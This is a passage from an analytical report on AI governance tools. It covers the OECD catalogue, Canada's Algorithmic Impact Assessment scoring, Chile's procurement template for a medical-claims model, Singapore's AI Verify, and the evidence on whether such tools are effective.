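Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, responded quickly to the criticism. She told Andrews that the OECD was aware of WPF's concerns and agreed with them, but that it could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. She said it was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool, and that it welcomed suggestions for how to red-team (deliberately try to break) methods such as SHAP and LIME.

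Most of the entries whose later history is known stayed in the catalogue after that exchange. At least seven of the 15 were still there in 2025: AI Fairness 360 in April, five metrics including SHAP and LIME on the OECD's list in November, and *Aequitas* in December. The *Aequitas* entry dates from February 2022, so either somebody had updated it or the OECD had not applied its two-year rule.

Keeping the entries is defensible, since researchers and auditors have legitimate uses for these methods, but the lack of warnings is harder to defend. In February 2026, more than two years after Perset had agreed with the concerns, the SHAP page had a citation count, GitHub figures and a link for proposing changes to the entry, but no warning beyond the general disclaimer. In August 2026 the OECD added a toolkit to the catalogue that helps teams decide whether an AI agent is ready for release, a use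 in which a faulty test could do considerable damage.

The OECD's website has since published a broader argument for better testing. Lee Tiedrich, who led a Duke University group that contributed to the catalogue, wrote the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which the OECD dates to 31 July 2026. Tiedrich starts from a finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that evaluations often fail to predict how AI will perform in the real world, because test scores are inflated or the test conditions are too different. The steps are:

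1. Balance common standards with adaptation to local languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test AI systems throughout their lives, since laboratory results may not hold up in use.
3. Train qualified examiners and find ways to explain results to the public while protecting trade secrets.
4. Tailor tests to the technology, the setting and the organisation's role, such as developing a model or deploying it.
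5. Develop evaluations with contributions from many countries and groups, building on existing work such as NIST's zero drafts.

The roadmap is about evaluating AI systems, and Tiedrich doesn't discuss the catalogue or governance tools as a category. Tiedrich comes closest to Dixon's concern in the fourth step, which includes a call to keep assessing whether evaluation methods suit new technologies and settings. For the catalogue, that would mean periodically checking whether a method like SHAP still suits the systems people use it on. The article carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's, so it doesn't commit the organisation to these checks.

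## What governments learned by using the tools

Kaye and Dixon based *Risky Analysis* mainly on documents. Kaye then went to the people who use the tools. In 2024 she wrote two articles, on Canada and Chile, for the World Privacy Forum's "AI Governance on the Ground" series, and in 2025 she presented a workshop paper that also covered Singapore. Dixon edited both articles. She and Kaye also discussed how the tools had evolved in the forum's 2025 podcast episode, *How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile*.

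For the articles, Kaye read policy documents and interviewed two Canadian officials who oversee their government's risk questionnaire and an immigration lawyer who has criticised it. In Chile, she spoke to two staff members at an agency that was buying AI and to researchers at the university lab advising it. Interviews like these are a good way to learn how a tool fits into an office's work and what frustrates its users, but they can't establish how common a problem is or whether a tool made any decision more accurate. Officials also have some reason to speak well of a tool they run.

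### How Canada turns answers into a risk level

Canadian federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about their clients. The rule dates from 2019, and agencies had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into compliance, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting US risk guidance to Canada. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. An earlier version had 51 and 34.

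The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including 55 for questions about data, 52 for questions about the system's impact, and only 15 for questions about the algorithm. The percentage of these points a system receives determines its level. The numbers of reviewers below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected impact | Outside experts required |
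|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | At least one |
| III | 51–75% | High | At least one |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | At least two |

The level also affects how much humans must be involved in the decisions. Other duties, such as consulting lawyers and monitoring outcomes, apply at every level.

An agency can earn up to 77 points for its answers on mitigation, and if it earns at least 80% of them, it can take 15% off its risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to level II, where the rules are looser.

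Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the agency gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system seem safer than it may be. If a system deserves 48 points (28%, level II) but the team can't answer risk questions worth 8 of them, the system scores 40 (24%) and is rated level I.

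Errors in an agency's answers on the form may go unnoticed outside the agency. Peer reviewers begin by checking the answers and should not continue until the agency has dealt with any discrepancies, but peer review is required only from level II. The rules below that level are light. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage claim recalculations, the model scored 30 points, which put it at level I, so the agency did not need a peer review, a gender-based analysis or a notice to the people affected.

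Anyone with the scoring rules and a few invented projects could find these problems without running an AI system, which supports Dixon's case for testing tools before release. Finding out whether the points measure risk at all is harder. In *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), officials explained that they set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. That is a reasonable start, but validating the points would require showing that systems with higher scores go on to do more harm, and the Secretariat's page on the tool contains no such evidence.

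### What Canadians learned from the assessments

Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. The Secretariat's page has no running total, but the *Open Government Portal* has a border agency assessment released in November 2024, and the government added one on facial recognition for passports in August 2025. The total is at least 24, unless agencies have withdrawn some.

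That number is small compared with the 409 AI systems in the federal register that the government released in November 2025. The gap doesn't show how many assessments are missing, because the register also covers systems that play no part in administrative decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries contained a lot about technical capabilities but little about the training and discretion of the staff who operate the systems.

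In 2023, the government extended the rules to agencies' internal services and required agencies to publish their AIA and peer-review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). It also added Gender-Based Analysis Plus to the assessment process. In this analysis, staff examine how a system affects people by sex and gender together with factors such as age, disability, ethnicity, economic status and language.

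IT departments ran many of the early assessments. Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, the two officials Kaye interviewed, said that quality improves when lawyers and subject specialists work alongside the computer scientists. This is plausible, since the questions range from security classifications to human dignity, but it is only their impression. The Secretariat could test it by having an IT team and a mixed team assess the same system and comparing their scores. If two competent teams put the same system at different levels, the questionnaire is unreliable, which reading assessments one at a time would not reveal.

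Kaye's best example of a practical benefit comes from William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia. Tao and other lawyers had asked for the gender-based analyses of the immigration department's automated tools, with little success. Then the department published one alongside its assessment of a triage tool for a youth work programme. The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants.

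They learned this from a supporting document and could not have learned it from the risk score. A lawyer can check whether a client's travel history is correct but can do very little with a system's level II score. If agencies had published only the score, the assessment would have been little help to the people it is supposed to protect.

### Buying a medical-claims model in Chile

Chile's social security agency, SUSESO, decides workers' final administrative appeals over medical-leave pay. In 2023, about 80 staff handled around 200,000 claims, or 2,500 each. *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (Kaye, 2024) follows two projects the agency hoped would help: a new model to speed up medical-leave claims, and an audit of a model it already used for occupational mental-health claims.

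SUSESO chose the vendors using a bidding template from ChileCompra, the national procurement agency. The template was mandatory for about a year from December 2022 and required bidders to address accuracy, transparency, explainability and bias as well as price. Rodrigo Moya, who managed both projects, told Kaye that price and competition still counted for more. He would have given more weight to a vendor's experience with data protection, reducing bias and explaining models.

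Weights like these can decide which bid wins. Suppose, using invented figures rather than ChileCompra's, that a cheap bid scores 100 on price and 50 on everything else, while a more expensive one scores 70 and 90. The cheap bid wins by 80 to 78 if price makes up 60% of the total, but loses by 70 to 82 if price makes up 40%. An agency can therefore ask every bidder about discrimination and still buy the system that does worse on it because that system is cheaper.

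Moya nonetheless thought the template was useful. It made him spend time on ethical questions despite his deadlines and budget, and it helped persuade colleagues in areas such as finance that those questions mattered. Suppliers also had to produce impact analyses to win the work. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) reports that even some large vendors were unfamiliar with AI ethics and the related requirements, so ChileCompra had to develop guides and training.

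The evaluators of both models used two fairness metrics, among other tools. Statistical parity difference is one group's rate of favourable decisions minus another's. The disparate impact ratio is one rate divided by the other. This is the same calculation that the four-fifths rule uses in US hiring, here applied to Chilean medical claims. Kaye doesn't report whether the evaluators also used the rule's 80% threshold.

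A model can pass or fail the same test depending on whether approvals or refusals are counted. Suppose a model approves 72% of men's claims and 60% of women's. The difference is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 0.83, which would pass an 80% test. The refusal rates are 28% and 40%, and their ratio is 0.70, which would fail. Neither calculation takes into account whether the claimants were ill.

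Moya was more worried that supporters of full automation could cite a low risk of bias as a reason to remove humans from the decision, although a small average risk may still mean a serious loss for some claimants. He wanted the models to support human decisions, but the template had no guidance on how staff and software should share the work. People in other government agencies had told Kaye about similar gaps.

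ChileCompra revoked the template in December 2023 to adapt it to a new procurement law, not because of the faults Moya described. It also issued non-binding guidance for agencies. ChileCompra has continued to work with the university lab, GobLab, and advised on ethical considerations in SUSESO's tenders.

### What companies test in Singapore

Singapore's AI Verify is mainly for companies that want to test their own systems. The government launched it as a pilot in May 2022, released the code in June 2023 and extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The framework lists 106 process checks under 11 principles, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency, six for fairness and one for explainability. The number of checks is a poor measure of how demanding they are, especially as companies can also run software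 tests on their models.

Companies use those tests to check a model's "declared performance", in the words of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* likewise says that developers and owners can use the framework to demonstrate their claims, but that it doesn't define ethical standards. If a lender declares that its model approves one group at 70% of another group's rate, and the test confirms the figure, the claim is true but the gap remains. A customer who sees only that the lender used AI Verify might assume that the model treats the groups more equally than it does.

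Kaye (2025), in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, compared Singapore's AI Verify with the Canadian and Chilean tools. In all three cases, she identified areas for further analysis and possible refinement, including how people apply and interpret the metrics and what interests and motives they bring to the tools.

In Singapore, companies choose to test products that they also want to sell, so it is easy to see why their motives matter. IMDA, the government agency behind AI Verify, has published endorsements from companies. The founder of UCARE.AI expected the framework to be valuable to many organisations, and the chief executive of X0PA.AI called the initiative extremely helpful. Both companies had advised on the tool's design. Their praise is good evidence that companies want such a tool, but it does little to show that the tool finds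 faults they would rather not know about.

### Faults that appear only in use

Kaye's main conclusion in the 2025 paper is that governance tools need adequate assessment before release, but that people may have to use them in context to discover some faults.

Her cases are mixed evidence for the second part. An experienced procurement officer could have spotted the Chilean template's heavy weight on price and its lack of guidance on human involvement by reading a draft. Other discoveries depended on use. ChileCompra learned how unprepared the vendors were by asking them to bid, and Moya saw how a reassuring fairness score could be used to argue for full automation. A laboratory test of the metric would not have revealed that risk, because the metric may have worked perfectly.

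This finding mostly completes Dixon's call. The Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle that she and Kaye recommended in 2023 already includes trying a tool and revising it. But the finding limits the value of a certificate issued before release, since the tool's publisher would have to keep collecting evidence afterwards. Publishers might also release poor tools and treat the complaints as research, so it matters that Kaye puts assessment first.

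Learning by using the tools can also harm people who never agreed to take part. The risk depends on whether the AI system already affects decisions. SUSESO evaluated its medical-leave model during development, so a fault in the template could waste the agency's time but not cost a claimant any wages. Its mental-health model was already in use when the audit began. If the auditors relied on a misleading metric, a biased model could pass the audit and stay in use.

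Agencies can therefore learn a good deal at low risk by trying a governance tool on a model that is not yet live. Staff can run the model on past claims, or on new ones while the people deciding them can't see its output. Some trials will eventually have to involve real decisions, because these tests don't show how decision-makers respond to the model's advice, which was Moya's concern. People whose cases are included in those trials should at least know about them and be able to get a human to reconsider the decision. Under Canada's rules, a level I system can go live without notice to the people affected. The agency should also record which cases the system was used in, so that it can reopen them if the governance tool proves faulty.

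Some people need a say in an AI pilot before it starts. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes one in San José, California, in which companies trained software to detect potholes and illegal dumping in street images, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in. The city's privacy office had been working with researchers on an impact assessment process through which community groups could respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Somebody living in a van can't opt out of the photographs, and an appeal process is little use to them if they don't know the software has flagged them.

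### Usability and effectiveness

None of these cases shows whether governance tools make AI systems better. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024), an independent review of 37 publications, found the same gap across the field. The publications discuss evaluations of responsible-AI tools, a category that overlaps heavily with WPF's category of AI governance tools. Most of the evaluations were about usability (whether people can understand a tool and work with it). Effectiveness (whether the tool changes how developers work and what they build) got much less attention.

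A usability test of Canada's AIA would show whether officials understand the questions and can finish the form. An effectiveness test would show whether agencies that complete it then change their systems, and whether people are treated better as a result. A tool can be usable without being effective, and a questionnaire may be very easy because it never prompts anyone to reconsider a project. Berman, Goyal and Madaio also found weaknesses in how evaluations were designed, including their tasks and choice of participants. They suggested borrowing methods from education and medicine, where researchers often compare people who receive an intervention with people who don't.

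Some later work has moved in that direction. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) had participants read either a short card or a full impact assessment report, then write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The study compared the two formats by the quality of the emails, but nobody changed an AI system as a result.

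Other recent studies are further from testing effectiveness. Do and colleagues (2025) studied AI governance practitioners' experiences and found needs that current tools did not fully address. *Impact Matters!* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI projects for sustainability and public interest, and treats the impact of the audit method itself as an open controversy. These examples give little reason to think that tests of effectiveness are routine, though finding out whether they have become more common would require repeating the 2024 scoping study.

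Kaye's interviews offer some evidence that the Chilean template worked, since Moya said it changed how he and his suppliers worked. ChileCompra has the material for a stronger test because the template was mandatory for only about a year. Researchers could compare AI contracts from before, during and after that period, counting how many vendors delivered a bias analysis and how many agencies altered or rejected a model because of one. The new procurement law and rapid changes in AI would complicate the comparison, but it would still be more informative than another survey of whether officials found the form easy to use.
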